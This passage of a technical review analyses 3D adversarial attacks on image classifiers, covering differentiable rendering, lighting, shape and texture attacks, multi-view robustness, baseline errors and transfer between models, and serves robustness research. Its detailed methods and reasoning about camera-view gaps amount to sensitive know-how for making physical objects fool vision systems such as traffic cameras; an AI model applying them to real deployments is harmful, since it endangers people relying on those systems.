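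Physically based renderers follow rays of light through the scene, including shadows, reflections and several bounces. According to Liu, Li and colleagues, a differentiable ray tracer by Li and colleagues (2018) extended gradients to these secondary effects. It takes extra samples along the edges of triangles, where visibility changes abruptly, so it also accounts for moving outlines. This takes computing time and leaves random noise in both the image and the gradient, and EOT would incur both again for every sampled pose. The result also depends on how accurately the scene is described. If the scene file defines a glossy painted surface as matt, the renderer will not add the gloss.

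### Altering light and shape with exact derivatives

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, took a shortcut around the visibility problem. They reasoned that an infinitesimal movement of a vertex does not change which face a pixel shows, so they ignored visibility changes and kept only the effect on shading. For the vertices $V$, the renderer's factor in the chain rule then becomes

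$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial V} \approx \frac{\partial I}{\partial N}\,\frac{\partial N}{\partial V},$$

where $N$ stands for the normals of the faces.

The last factor describes how much a triangle tilts when one of its corners moves. Moving a corner perpendicular to the surface by a small distance $e$ tilts the triangle by about $e/h$ radians, where $h$ is the triangle's height at that corner. Moving the corner within the triangle's own plane does not tilt it. With a displacement of 0.002, the limit in one test, and a height of 0.01, the tilt is about 11°. The meshes were divided into more than 10,000 vertices to give the attack more freedom, and the smaller triangles also make each displacement more effective. On a matt object, this kind of shape attack in effect changes the pattern of light and shade on the surface. The pattern stays in place when the camera moves but changes when the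 lamp moves.

They described the lighting with spherical harmonics, smooth patterns over a sphere that add up to a lighting pattern much as sine waves add up to a sound. They used 49 coefficients for each of three colour channels, so the attack had 147 numbers to adjust. Because these patterns vary slowly, the attack cannot produce light that changes sharply from one direction to the next, and the results tend to look like plausible lighting. Changing only the lighting sometimes made the classifier ResNet-101 output "miniskirt" or "water tower", and reshaping a banana made it output "slug". When they restricted the lighting to a model of the daytime sky, with only cloudiness and two sun angles to adjust, adversarial lighting still existed but was harder to find.

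They also tested how well the lighting and shape changes carried over to other views and classifiers. They took 500 views of an object that the classifier labelled correctly, ran the attack on a few of them and tested the rest. Lighting optimised for one view succeeded in 29.4% of the unseen views, and lighting optimised for five views succeeded in 64.2%. For shape, the rates were 0.6% and 3.6%. One probable reason is that light changes the look of the whole object from every side, while a few thousand small dents form a pattern as fragile as the single-view perturbations of flat images. On classifiers the attack had not used, the two kinds of change did about equally well, with success rates of 43.5% to 81.2% for lighting and 40.1% to 71.1% for shape. These figures come without error rates for unaltered renders.

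Xiao and colleagues objected to this work because the lighting changes are plainly visible, an attacker outdoors can't control the light, and some of the wrong labels are close to the right ones, such as "elephant" for a jaguar. They also argued that a custom renderer makes it difficult to tell whether the object or the renderer causes the error. The objection about labels doesn't fit every case, since the classifier labels one of the reshaped objects, a turtle, as "assault rifle". The objection about renderers is more serious, but it applies to any attack tested only in the renderer that produced it, including most of the *MeshAdv* experiments.

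### Normals, materials and search without gradients

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, compared several kinds of change on the same images. Their differentiable renderer took a map of surface normals, a map of the incoming light and a description of the material, and they altered each input in turn with the camera fixed. They attacked AlexNet and ResNet-34, two classifiers trained further on renders of 55 object types. The attack was untargeted and ran for 120 steps. In the table, "image change" is the root-mean-square change per pixel, in thousandths of the full brightness range.

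| What the attack altered | AlexNet: success | AlexNet: image change | ResNet-34: success | ResNet-34: image change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels directly | 100.0% | 5.7 | 99.6% | 5.1 |
| Surface normals | 89.3% | 10.8 | 88.4% | 9.3 |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 25.8 | 14.2% | 29.3 |
| Material | 18.9% | 25.8 | 3.4% | 55.2 |
| Normals, lighting and material | 94.4% | 18.1 | 94.9% | 16.4 |

The normals did best among the physical properties because the normal map, like an image, has one entry per pixel, and each entry affects only its own spot in the image, whereas lighting and material change many pixels at once. Because the entries can be edited independently, the map need not match any real surface, so the 89% is hard to interpret as a result about shape. Xiao and colleagues warn that such a map may imply implausible shapes. On a mesh, moving one vertex tilts several faces together, which removes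 much of that freedom.

For higher image quality, Zeng and colleagues also used Blender, a 3D program whose renderer gives no gradients. They estimated the gradient by trial instead. For one number $X_d$ in the scene, they rendered the image with slightly more and slightly less of it and took

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial X_d} \approx \frac{C(X + \delta e_d) - C(X - \delta e_d)}{2\delta},$$

where $e_d$ changes only the $d$-th number and $\delta = 10^{-4}$. Each scene had 14 adjustable numbers, five for lighting and three each for the object's rotation, position and overall colour, so a full gradient takes 28 renders. A texture of 1024 × 1024 texels would need about 6.3 million renders for a single step, while backpropagation gets all of those derivatives from one.

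The attack succeeded in 14 of 102 cases against AlexNet and 6 of 102 against ResNet-34. The same kind of search, applied directly to the pixels for the same number of steps, succeeded in 99 and 102 cases. The scene attack's low success rate is therefore probably due less to the missing gradients than to the scene's 14 numbers, which offer too few ways to fool the classifier when a penalty limits visible change. Zeng and colleagues add that a stronger optimiser might find more successful attacks. Their experiments on answering questions about images showed a similar gap, with 22 successes in 100 for the scene and 66 for pixels.

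They also looked for physical changes that would reproduce a successful pixel attack. Against AlexNet, these changes preserved the wrong label in only 8 of 233 cases, and in most of the others the original label returned. However, pixel attacks do correspond to changing the surface colour separately at every point, and an attacker who controls the texture comes closest to being able to do this.

### MeshAdv from a fixed view

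*MeshAdv* put texture and shape through the same test. Xiao and colleagues minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}},$$

with gradients from the Neural Mesh Renderer. For a classifier whose output for label $k$ is $g_k$, the adversarial loss is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_k \left[\, y'_k \log g_k + (1 - y'_k)\log(1 - g_k) \,\right],$$

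where $y'_k$ is 1 for the target label and 0 for every other. It falls when the target's probability rises and when the other labels' probabilities drop.

The smoothness loss depends on what the attack alters. For texture, it adds up the squared colour differences between neighbouring pixels of the render. For shape, smoothing the image would not stop the vertices from tangling, so it compares the displacements $\Delta v$ of neighbouring vertices instead:

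$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_i \sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \lVert \Delta v_i - \Delta v_q \rVert_2^2.$$

They tuned $\lambda$ separately for each attack by binary search, with five rounds of 1,000 steps.

The objects were aeroplanes, bicycles, boats, bottles, chairs, dining tables and sofas from PASCAL3D+, a collection of everyday 3D models. Xiao and colleagues started every object in one constant colour so that the classifier had to rely on shape. They drew camera positions from all around the object, at elevations from level with it to directly above, and kept the lamp within 60° of the viewing direction. With 72 settings per class and six wrong targets for each setting, the seven classes gave 3,024 attacks per classifier and type of change.

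Changing the shape worked as well as changing the texture, succeeding in 100% of these attacks on DenseNet and 99.8% on Inception-v3. Success rates were at least 98.6% even for the hardest target label. Vertices moved furthest where the surface curves sharply and is close to the camera, such as along edges. Xiao and colleagues explain that moving a vertex there considerably changes the normals and therefore the shading. The method also worked against the detector YOLOv3 in a few example scenes, where slightly altering a model of a rabbit on a desk made the detector miss the desk.

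Like the texture rates, these rates cover only the settings that Xiao and colleagues fixed in advance and used for the optimisation. Success was lower when they tested altered shapes from unseen angles.

The texture changes were small, with an average root-mean-square difference of 0.011 per face for DenseNet and 0.013 for Inception-v3. Both are about three levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The average includes the unchanged faces on the far side of the object, so if half of the faces are visible, the visible ones changed by about 1.4 times the reported figure.

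Xiao and colleagues also ran a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each altered object appeared on screen for two seconds, and the participant then chose between its true class and the attack's target. The study collected 3,820 answers from 49 people, and 99.29% were correct. This is good evidence that people still recognise the objects, which is part of what makes an example adversarial. Xiao and colleagues call the changes barely noticeable, but participants were not asked whether they noticed them. Someone who saw odd blotches on an aeroplane would still correctly choose "aeroplane" over "bicycle".

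### What the naturalness penalties measure

Most attacks contain some term that is meant to keep the object looking natural. The most common is total variation, which, as Hull and colleagues write it for a texture $x$, is

$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2}.$$

A smoothness loss penalises differences between neighbouring texels, which suppresses fine noise. Its formula affects the resulting pattern. If a row of texels goes from black to white, total variation gives a penalty of 1 whether the change happens in one jump or in 100 equal steps. The squared differences in *MeshAdv* give 1 for the jump but only 0.01 for the gradual change, so they favour soft blotches over patches with sharp borders. Neither formula penalises a uniform colour, even if the whole object is bright green.

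Where the attacker computes the penalty also matters. A penalty computed on the texture image misses abrupt changes along the seams, where triangles that touch on the object lie apart in the image. The adversarial logo attack computes total variation on the rendered logo, which avoids the seam problem but covers only the parts in view. *MeshAdv* sums the penalty over the whole render, so it includes the contrast between the object and its background, which has nothing to do with how natural the texture looks.

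Colour-distance penalties compare the altered object with the original, so they would penalise the green chair. Zeng and colleagues measure the distance in the rendered image so that changes of normals, light and position are on one scale. But their measure is an average over pixels, so a faint change everywhere can have the same value as a strong change in a few places. The value is 0.01 if every pixel changes by 0.01, and also if one pixel in a hundred changes by 0.1 and the rest stay the same, though the second change might well be easier to see.

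A large pixel distance doesn't always look wrong, either. Liu, Tao and colleagues show renders in which a change of lighting or shape alters some pixels by as much as 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. These renders still look like pictures of an object, while pixel noise under the same limit ruins the image. The evidence is a set of examples rather than a test on viewers, but the point is hard to dispute, since walking from shade into sunlight changes most of the pixels in a photograph. Liu, Tao and colleagues conclude that attackers should limit the physical change instead of the pixel change. Zeng and colleagues chose the pixel limit partly because a rotation, a shift and a change of colour have no obvious common threshold.

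For altered shapes, the penalties apply to the mesh. The displacement penalty in *MeshAdv* encourages neighbouring vertices to move together, but it is zero when the entire object shifts and small when the object stretches gradually. The Chamfer distance, another common choice, finds the nearest point on the original surface for each point on the altered one, does the same in reverse, and averages the distances. It keeps the altered surface near the original but hardly responds to shallow dents, even though a dent of 0.002 in a fine mesh can tilt a face by 11° and show up clearly under a lamp. Hull and colleagues list such terms as ways to keep meshes realistic and avoid faults like surfaces that pass through each other, but penalties only make these faults less likely.

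None of these formulas accounts for what objects usually look like. A car covered in large, smooth patches of purple and orange can have low total variation and only printable colours, yet passers-by would notice it. A stop sign with a little fine-grained dirt would score worse on smoothness but attract no attention.

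## How well does the effect hold as the viewpoint changes?

*MeshAdv* succeeds nearly 100% of the time, but only at the camera positions that Xiao and colleagues used to compute each attack. An attacker who cannot control the camera needs to know from how many directions an altered object fools the vision model, and where it fails.

### Mean, worst view and gaps

For a finished object, let $s(P)$ be the share of images from camera position $P$ in which the attack reaches its goal, with lighting and background varying between images. The position $P$ includes the azimuth (the camera's direction around the object), the elevation and the distance. Multi-view robustness is this whole function, but most papers report only its mean,

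$$\bar{s} = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim D}\left[s(P)\right],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of camera positions in the test. The worst view is the minimum of $s(P)$ over all positions. A gap is a connected region of positions in which $s(P)$ stays below some chosen level, such as 10%.

Two objects with the same mean success rate can behave very differently as the viewpoint changes. Suppose a camera circles each object at a fixed height and takes one picture per degree, and the classifier is wrong on 80% of the 360 pictures of each object. The 72 pictures it gets right form one continuous sector for object A, but are every fifth picture for object B.

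A fixed camera at a random angle has a 20% chance of getting the correct label for either object. With object A, however, small movements rarely change the outcome, and an attacker who knows which sector produces correct labels can turn that sector away from the camera and succeed every time. With object B, a turn of one degree can change the label, so slight vibration would produce mostly wrong labels and some correct ones.

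The difference is larger for a camera that circles the object. At 10° per second, object A yields 7.2 seconds of uninterrupted correct labels, and a majority vote over five successive pictures is correct almost throughout the sector. For object B, the vote is always wrong because any five successive pictures contain only one correct label. If B's failures were random instead of evenly spaced, the vote would be correct about 6% of the time.

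A camera on a passing car may cover only 60° of the circle. If that arc starts at a random angle, it has a 63% chance of missing object A's sector entirely, in which case every picture misleads the classifier. With object B, the classifier would always label 12 of the 60 pictures correctly.

*Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (2024) shows that a sticker on one part of an object fails from other sides, which leaves a continuous range of viewpoints where the attack doesn't work. Its method therefore arranges several stickers over the whole texture.

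For a circling camera to benefit from a gap, the system must also combine its pictures well. A simple program can take a majority vote, but a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, may receive several pictures at once and have to reconcile them itself. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) found that such models struggle to match objects across views and to notice when views contradict each other.

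### Optimising for the average or the worst view

EOT minimises the average loss over camera positions. An attacker who wants no gaps could instead solve a minimax problem,

$$\min_{x} \; \max_{P} \; \mathcal{L}(x, P),$$

which looks for the texture $x$ whose loss is lowest at its hardest position.

The three-view example from the section on EOT shows a trade-off between the mean margin and the smallest margin. The averaged step left a margin of 0.07 from the front. A step of the same length, chosen to maximise the smallest margin, gives the texture (0.73, 0.73), with margins of 0.45 from the front, 0.95 from the side and 0.45 from the rear. The mean margin falls from 0.68 to 0.62, but the smallest margin is nearly seven times as large.

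Minimax optimisation has two practical problems. First, the attacker has to find the hardest position again after each change to the texture, and this search is also difficult. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, searched for poses that mislead a classifier and found the objective highly non-convex, so following its gradient can lead to a pose that is harder than those near it but not the hardest overall. Second, the texture may not be able to mislead the model from every view. A thin object seen edge-on, for example, may show too few texels, and a minimax attack would keep optimising for that view while others remained easy to improve.

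*On Multiview Robustness of 3D Adversarial Attacks* (Yao, So and colleagues, 2020) describes an untargeted attack that goes through a grid of training views and skips each one that the classifier already gets wrong. For each of the others, it moves every texture value by 0.001 in the direction that makes the correct label less likely. It repeats this until the classifier is wrong in every training view, so the stopping rule is a worst-view condition. The steps themselves are not minimax, because they give equal weight to every view the classifier still gets right, however close that view is to being misclassified.

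### MeshAdv on unseen views

Xiao and colleagues tested how well an altered object fools a classifier from new directions. They optimised one mesh over renders from 5, 10 or 15 azimuths within a range, then sampled 20 unseen views from the same range. The table gives the share of unseen views that the classifier assigned the target label.

| Training views | Azimuth 45° to 60° | Azimuth 35° to 70° | Azimuth 15° to 75° |
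|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

More training views helped in every range, and wider ranges were harder. The larger gaps between training views in wide ranges don't fully explain the difference. The success rate was 67% with five views over 15°, 58% with ten over 35° and 48% with fifteen over 60°, although the average spacing was 3° to 4° in all three cases. The remaining decline is probably because one set of changes has to work in views that differ more from each other.

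This experiment altered the shape of the objects, not their texture. An attacker who controls the texture can put a separate pattern on each side, so the table can't show how quickly a texture loses its effect as the viewpoint changes. The widest range of viewpoints covers only a sixth of the circle, and every test view lies inside the range used for optimisation.

The test also has no clean baseline. Xiao and colleagues checked how often the classifier labels the unaltered object correctly in the fixed views, but they don't report this for the 20 unseen views. Nor do they report how often it gives the unaltered object the target label in those views. That rate is probably low, because a targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer, but it may not be zero. The targets in their main experiments came from the same seven classes as the objects, and a classifier might mistake a plain grey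 sofa for a chair from some angles without any attack.

### Failures without an attack

A missing baseline matters much more for untargeted attacks than for targeted ones. In the EOT simulations, Athalye and colleagues found that Inception-v3 labelled renders of the unaltered objects correctly only 68.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 31.2 percentage points, so an attack that changed nothing would have an untargeted success rate of about 31%. The classifier gave the unaltered objects their randomly chosen target label in only 0.01% of renders, so the mean targeted rate of 83.4% needs almost no correction.

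To leave these natural failures out, let $c(P) = 1$ if the classifier labels the unaltered object correctly from $P$ and 0 otherwise. The fair untargeted rate is then

$$s_{\text{fair}} = \frac{\sum_P c(P)\, s(P)}{\sum_P c(P)}.$$

After the EOT attack, the classifier gave the correct label in 1.1% of renders, so the attack must have removed the correct label from about 98% of the views that had it. EOT therefore still looks very effective after the correction. An attack with a raw rate of 40% would look much weaker.

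Alcorn and colleagues studied such natural failures systematically by rendering 30 detailed 3D models of vehicles and street objects against a plain background. Inception-v3 was right 83.23% of the time on 36 ordinary views per object (12 directions at each of three distances). When they chose the position and rotation at random, it labelled the median object correctly in 3.09% of renders.

The 3% accuracy comes from random poses that vary in distance as well as rotation. Many of them show a small, distant object, and the correct labels cluster at close range, so the figure does not measure the accuracy a camera would get by circling the object nearby. More relevant to a moving camera, turns of only about 10° around the vertical axis, 8° in pitch or 9° in roll can cause an error. Lighting mattered much less. For the median object, accuracy differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between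 bright, medium and dark settings, although it was already so low that it could not fall much further.

The same poses often cause errors across different objects and classifiers. Inception-v3 misclassified all 15 four-wheeled vehicles at 83% of the sampled poses. Of the poses that misled it, 99.9% also misled AlexNet and 99.4% misled ResNet-50. If someone tests an adversarial texture on a second classifier from unusual angles, some of its apparent success may therefore come from natural failures that both classifiers share. Alcorn and colleagues also found that training on misleading poses helped little with new objects of the same class.

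*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) used neural radiance fields to search for viewpoints that mislead classifiers. According to Hull and colleagues, the fields were trained on 100 images each of 3D objects from the online library BlenderKit. The transformer classifier ViT-B/16 resisted the attack better than ResNet-50, an older convolutional network.

Some later vision-language models still had this problem. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and Perin, 2024) found that Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and SigLIP often failed on such images, while Gemini 1.5 was very robust. People also did well, but when the images appeared only briefly, their accuracy dropped to about the level of the weaker networks. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) started from single photographs and found 3D changes to the object that misled several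 vision-language models. It also reproduced the misleading views with physical objects.

Research from 2025 and 2026 still finds strong effects of viewpoint, mostly in other tasks than classification:

- *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well vision models outline objects from new angles after seeing reference views. Quality generally fell as the angle moved away from those views. DINOv3 and CLIP were among the most stable models, while SigLIP2 and especially TIPS became much worse at extreme angles.
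- *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) took video frames that the model OV-Seg had misclassified and re-rendered the objects from more typical angles. It shows examples that OV-Seg then labelled correctly, which suggests that the viewpoint had caused those errors.
- *Every9D-22M* (2026) tested whether large vision models can estimate an object's orientation. The best existing model came within 30° of the right answer in 23.8% of cases, or 47.4% when the count allowed for symmetric objects.

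*Every9D-22M* also offers a possible explanation, which is that existing datasets contain mostly typical photographic viewpoints. Models trained on a wider range of viewpoints did considerably worse on the older benchmark ImageNet3D, where a preference for typical viewpoints raises scores. A model can therefore score well on a benchmark and still fail when an object is seen from above or behind.

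In a new attack experiment, the tester has to measure the unaltered object on the same model and from the same views as the altered one. These percentages can't replace that baseline, because Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4 behaved very differently on unusual poses even though they came from the same period.

### One texture, 64,800 views

Yao and colleagues did measure such a baseline. They built 3D models of five real objects from photographs and altered only the textures, using gradients from the Neural Mesh Renderer. They tested each object at every whole-degree combination of azimuth and elevation (64,800 views). The training grid had one view every 3° (7,200 views) or every 10° (648 views).

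The next table combines their results with those in the workshop version, *Multiview-Robust 3D Adversarial Examples of Real-world Objects* (2020). Each entry is the percentage of the 64,800 views that Inception-v3 misclassified.

| Object | Unaltered | Altered, 7,200 training views | Altered, 648 training views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey running shoe | 34.94% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Black running shoe | 34.79% | 100% | 99.04% |
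| Pineapple | 8.75% | 99.99% | 99.89% |
| Power drill | 22.96% | 99.99% | 99.77% |
| Teddy bear | 10.17% | 99.94% | 81.90% |

The classifier was wrong about a third of the time on each unaltered shoe, but the attack's effect clearly goes far beyond those errors. With the finer grid, at least 57,600 of the test views were not used in training the attack, so the results also show that a texture can keep its effect at viewpoints between the training views.

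The teddy bear shows that an attack can fail completely in its worst view even when its mean success rate is nearly perfect. At a rate of 99.94%, the classifier is still right in 42 views. With the coarser grid, it was right in about 11,700 views, even though the attack had succeeded in all 648 training views. The attack's failures here lie between the grid points, so no solid block of them can be wider than 10° in both directions. A camera moving around the bear would probably meet many short gaps rather than a long one, but only a map of the failures could confirm this.

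Yao and colleagues publish such a map for the unaltered grey shoe, marking every position from which the classifier recognises it. A reader who knows where a camera will be can look up whether the classifier fails on the unaltered shoe from there, which the 34.94% figure does not show.

Their grid also affects the averages because its equal angular steps crowd together above and below the object, like lines of longitude near the poles. About a third of the 64,800 views are within 30° of straight up or straight down, although these directions cover only 13% of a sphere. The baseline for the shoes therefore heavily weights views of the sole and the opening. This hardly matters for a success rate of 100%, but it could noticeably change the 34.94%.

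The size of the texture changes is unclear. Yao and colleagues' formula sums the loss over all training views before each step, and the grey shoe needed about 15 steps. At 0.001 per step, no colour value could change by more than about 0.015, or four of the usual 256 levels. But their pseudocode takes a separate step for every view that the classifier still gets right, which could add up to a much larger change. They describe the change as unnoticeable, based on example renders.

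Yao and colleagues kept the camera at a fixed distance, so their 100% applies only to viewpoints at that distance. They say that for one object much of the effect survived moderate changes of distance, but beyond a certain limit the classifier recognised the object again from some viewpoints.

These rates are much higher than the 28% to 79% in *MeshAdv*, where Xiao and colleagues altered shape, aimed for a specific label and used at most 15 training views. Yao and colleagues altered texture, accepted any wrong label and used hundreds or thousands of training views, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters most.

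Some of Yao and colleagues' results on other classifiers would also be easy to misread without the baseline. AlexNet mislabelled 46.1% of views of a shoe whose texture was optimised against the network MNASNet, but it already mislabelled 35.7% of views of the unaltered shoe.

### Attacks on images and attacks on objects

An attacker could also take many pictures of an object and alter each picture separately. This gives high success rates on those pictures but does not produce an adversarial object, because the alterations may give the same point on the surface different colours in different pictures.

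*NeRFail* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on eight synthetic objects, including a Lego model and a ship, seen from the upper hemisphere. Its attack uses a neural radiance field (NeRF) to locate the surface point behind each pixel in three reference views, and stores a colour change at each point. For a pixel in another view, it finds the surface point behind that pixel and blends the changes stored at the nearest points. The changes therefore stay attached to the object when the camera moves.

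The attack was tested in two versions, NeRFail-S and NeRFail. NeRFail-S takes an optimisation step for every training view, even if that view already misleads the classifier. NeRFail uses only views that do not yet mislead the classifier and looks for the smallest change that would. The baselines were ordinary noise computed separately for each image and a single "universal" noise pattern added to all images.

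Jiang and colleagues also trained a new NeRF on the altered images and rendered the object from it to test whether the changes were consistent enough to become part of a 3D model. The table gives untargeted success rates.

| Attack | Inception-v3: attacked views | Inception-v3: unseen views | Inception-v3: unseen views from new NeRF | ViT-B/16: attacked views | ViT-B/16: unseen views | ViT-B/16: unseen views from new NeRF |
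|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate noise per image | 59.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Universal noise pattern | 46.8% | 28.3% | 2.5% | 100.0% | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| NeRFail-S | 72.6% | 71.5% | 61.4% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| NeRFail | 66.0% | 38.0% | 42.4% | 98.9% | 77.3% | 77.9% |

The 0.0% for separate noise is close to inevitable. The method computes noise only for specific images, so it presumably has nothing to add to an unseen one, and the rate is that of clean images. The results from the new NeRF are more informative because the noise was present in all the training images. It almost disappeared when the NeRF combined them into one object, while the changes from NeRFail-S largely survived.

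The universal pattern shows that an attack can succeed on unseen views without being part of the object. It succeeded against ViT-B/16 in 97.3% of unseen views, but only because the attacker could add the same noise to each new image, including the background. An attacker who can alter only the object could not use this pattern, and its success rate fell to 1.4% with the new NeRF.

The classifiers' ordinary errors can't explain these differences. Jiang and colleagues trained the classifiers on the same eight objects, and accuracy on clean test images was 99.4% for Inception-v3 and 97.7% for ViT-B/16. However, choosing between eight familiar objects is a much narrower task than choosing between ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

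Attaching the changes to the object does not guarantee success from new directions either. For the ship, NeRFail misled Inception-v3 in 98.5% of the attacked views but only 17% of the unseen ones. The attack also needed large colour changes. In a test on Inception-v3, neither NeRFail nor NeRFail-S succeeded in more than 2% of unseen views when colour values could change by at most 8 out of 255. With a limit of 16, NeRFail-S succeeded in 58% and NeRFail in 38%. With a limit of 32, which Jiang and colleagues used in most experiments, the rates were 100% and 89%.

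Using more reference views did not always help. With two, three and four reference views, the success rate of NeRFail-S on unseen views rose from 47% to 58% and then 64%, but that of NeRFail rose from 19% to 38% and then fell to 33%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that additional views may conflict with each other.

They also describe earlier multi-view attacks, including one by Yao and colleagues, as typically limited to fixed angles, with little attention to unexplored views. But Yao and colleagues tested tens of thousands of views outside the training grid. Both papers found that changes tied to the surface can mislead a classifier from directions that the attack did not use. *Tex3D* reports a similar advantage of object textures over flat patches in robot experiments.

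A texture optimised for only one view occasionally works from others. *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?* shows a logo optimised for a single angle that hid its wearer from the detector YOLOv2 at that angle and 20 others. This is one successful example, and the angles may have been close enough together for the logo to look similar in all of them.

### What a sound test reports

A test's description should give the range and distribution of camera positions, including distance. A test meant to cover all directions should give equal weight to equal areas of the sphere of directions around the object. For a particular use, the distribution should match the positions of the actual cameras. For example, a traffic camera never sees the underside of a car, while a drone may see mostly the roof.

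The unaltered object should be tested too, with the same positions, lighting and model. Meloni and colleagues did this for two objects, counting Inception-v3's correct predictions over 60 views before and after the attack. Results should also be reported separately for each object, because thousands of neighbouring views of one shoe are weak evidence of how well the effect holds on a teddy bear.

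Test views must differ from the training views and be numerous enough to reveal gaps, the ranges of directions where the texture fails. A hundred random directions are enough to estimate the mean effect, but a 10° by 10° gap level with the object covers only 0.24% of the sphere, and all hundred views would miss it 78% of the time. A regular grid with 5° spacing can't miss a gap of that size and needs only 2,592 renders at each camera distance.

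Finally, the tester should publish a map of the results by view, next to the same map for the unaltered object. Anyone can then calculate the mean for another distribution of cameras, measure the widest gap, or trace a particular camera's path to see how long the classifier would give the correct label.

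## Does a texture made against one classifier fool another?

An attacker without access to the classifier that will classify the object must compute the texture on a surrogate and rely on transfer. The evidence for untargeted attacks is mixed. The lighting and shape changes made by Liu, Tao and colleagues often misled other classifiers, but Yao and colleagues' shoe texture raised AlexNet's error rate by only about 10 percentage points. Targeted attacks are harder to transfer because the other classifier has to output one particular label out of the 999 wrong ones in ImageNet.

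### Why directly optimised colours overfit

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (2025) compares an adversarial example that overfits its surrogate, and so does badly on new models, to a model that overfits its training data and does badly on new data.

A mesh leaves plenty of room for overfitting. With 10,000 vertices, the attacker has 30,000 colour values to adjust, each independently of the rest. Suppose that all of them matter equally to two classifiers, and that the attack changes each by a small amount in whichever direction raises the target's score on the surrogate. On the surrogate, all 30,000 contributions add up. On the victim, a contribution helps only if the two classifiers' gradients have the same sign for that colour value. If they agree for a share $q$ of the values, then

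$$\frac{\text{rise in the victim's score}}{\text{rise in the surrogate's score}} = q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1.$$

If the surrogate's and victim's gradients are unrelated, their signs agree half the time and the victim's score does not rise. At 52% agreement, the victim's score rises by only 4% as much as the surrogate's. Transfer is worse when the texture has many colours to adjust, because a tiny change to each is enough to fool the surrogate, and nothing then pushes the attack towards patterns that other classifiers also respond to.

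*Transferable 3D Adversarial Shape Completion using Diffusion Models* (2024) found that gradients vary significantly between classifier architectures. It studied classifiers that take a point cloud (an object given as a set of 3D points), a neighbouring field to adversarial textures.

Targeted attacks are harder to transfer, even with flat images, because they must produce one particular label. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), targeted attacks computed on ResNet-50 with the usual cross-entropy loss produced the target label in 5.1% of cases on the transformer Swin and 0.6% on ViT-B/16. These low rates are partly due to the loss. If $p$ is the probability ResNet-50 assigns to the target label, the gradient of $-\log p$ with respect to that label's raw score is $p - 1$. At $p = 0.99$, the gradient is a hundredth of its maximum size, so the attack nearly stops. A margin-based loss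 raised the average success rate over four transformers from 3.1% to 12.1%, which is still low.

### How TT3D changes colours indirectly

In *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (CVPR 2024), Huang, Dong and colleagues attribute overfitting to altering vertex colours directly. Their method, TT3D, therefore alters a function that produces the colours instead.

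The method starts from a few photographs of an object taken from different sides, and uses them to train a grid-based neural radiance field (NeRF). This kind of NeRF stores lists of numbers, called feature vectors, in a 3D grid. To find the colour at a point $v$, it looks up the features there and passes them through a small neural network:

$$c(v) = f\big(G(v;\, \theta_G);\, \theta_f\big),$$

where $G$ is the appearance grid with its stored features $\theta_G$, and $f$ is the colour network with its weights $\theta_f$. A separate grid and network give the density, which describes the shape. An algorithm called marching cubes then turns the shape into a mesh, and every vertex gets its colour from the formula above.

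During the attack, the renderer Nvdiffrast draws the mesh from random viewpoints, and the gradients pass through the vertex colours into $\theta_G$ and $\theta_f$. The attack also shifts the vertices slightly but keeps the connections between them. In the notation used earlier, with $g$ for the surrogate and $R$ for the renderer, it solves

$$\min_{V,\, \theta_G,\, \theta_f} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[L\big(g(R(M_{\text{adv}}; P)),\, y'\big)\right] + \beta\, Q(M_{\text{adv}}, M),$$

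where $L$ is the cross-entropy for the target label $y'$ and $Q$ collects the penalties. For robustness in the physical world, an EOT scheme also varies pose and distance, and changes the contrast and blur of the rendered images.

The penalty is a weighted sum of four terms,

$$Q = Q_{\text{rgb}} + 3000\, Q_{\text{cd}} + 0.001\, Q_{\text{lap}} + 0.01\, Q_{\text{edge}}.$$

- $Q_{\text{rgb}}$ is the average squared difference between renders of the altered and the original mesh from the same viewpoints.
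- $Q_{\text{cd}}$ is the Chamfer distance, which keeps the altered surface near the original.
- $Q_{\text{lap}}$ is a Laplacian smoothing term, intended to prevent the surface from passing through itself.
- $Q_{\text{edge}}$ penalises long edges, to keep the surface smooth.

The main experiments use $\beta = 1000$ and 250 epochs of optimisation.

The vertices are the only part TT3D still alters directly. Huang and colleagues found that changing the shape through the NeRF deformed the object badly. Limiting that deformation would have required running marching cubes repeatedly during the attack, which takes too long.

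### Success on eleven classifiers

Huang and colleagues attacked 100 objects from 30 ImageNet categories, choosing the target labels at random. They computed one set of attacks on ResNet-101 and another on DenseNet-121. They then rendered each object from 100 random viewpoints and ran eleven classifiers on the images. Nine were convolutional networks, including ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121, and two were the transformers Swin-B and ViT-B/16.

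The baseline, built for comparison, optimises vertex colours and positions directly. The table gives the share of images that received the target label. Each mean covers the ten classifiers other than the surrogate, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets.

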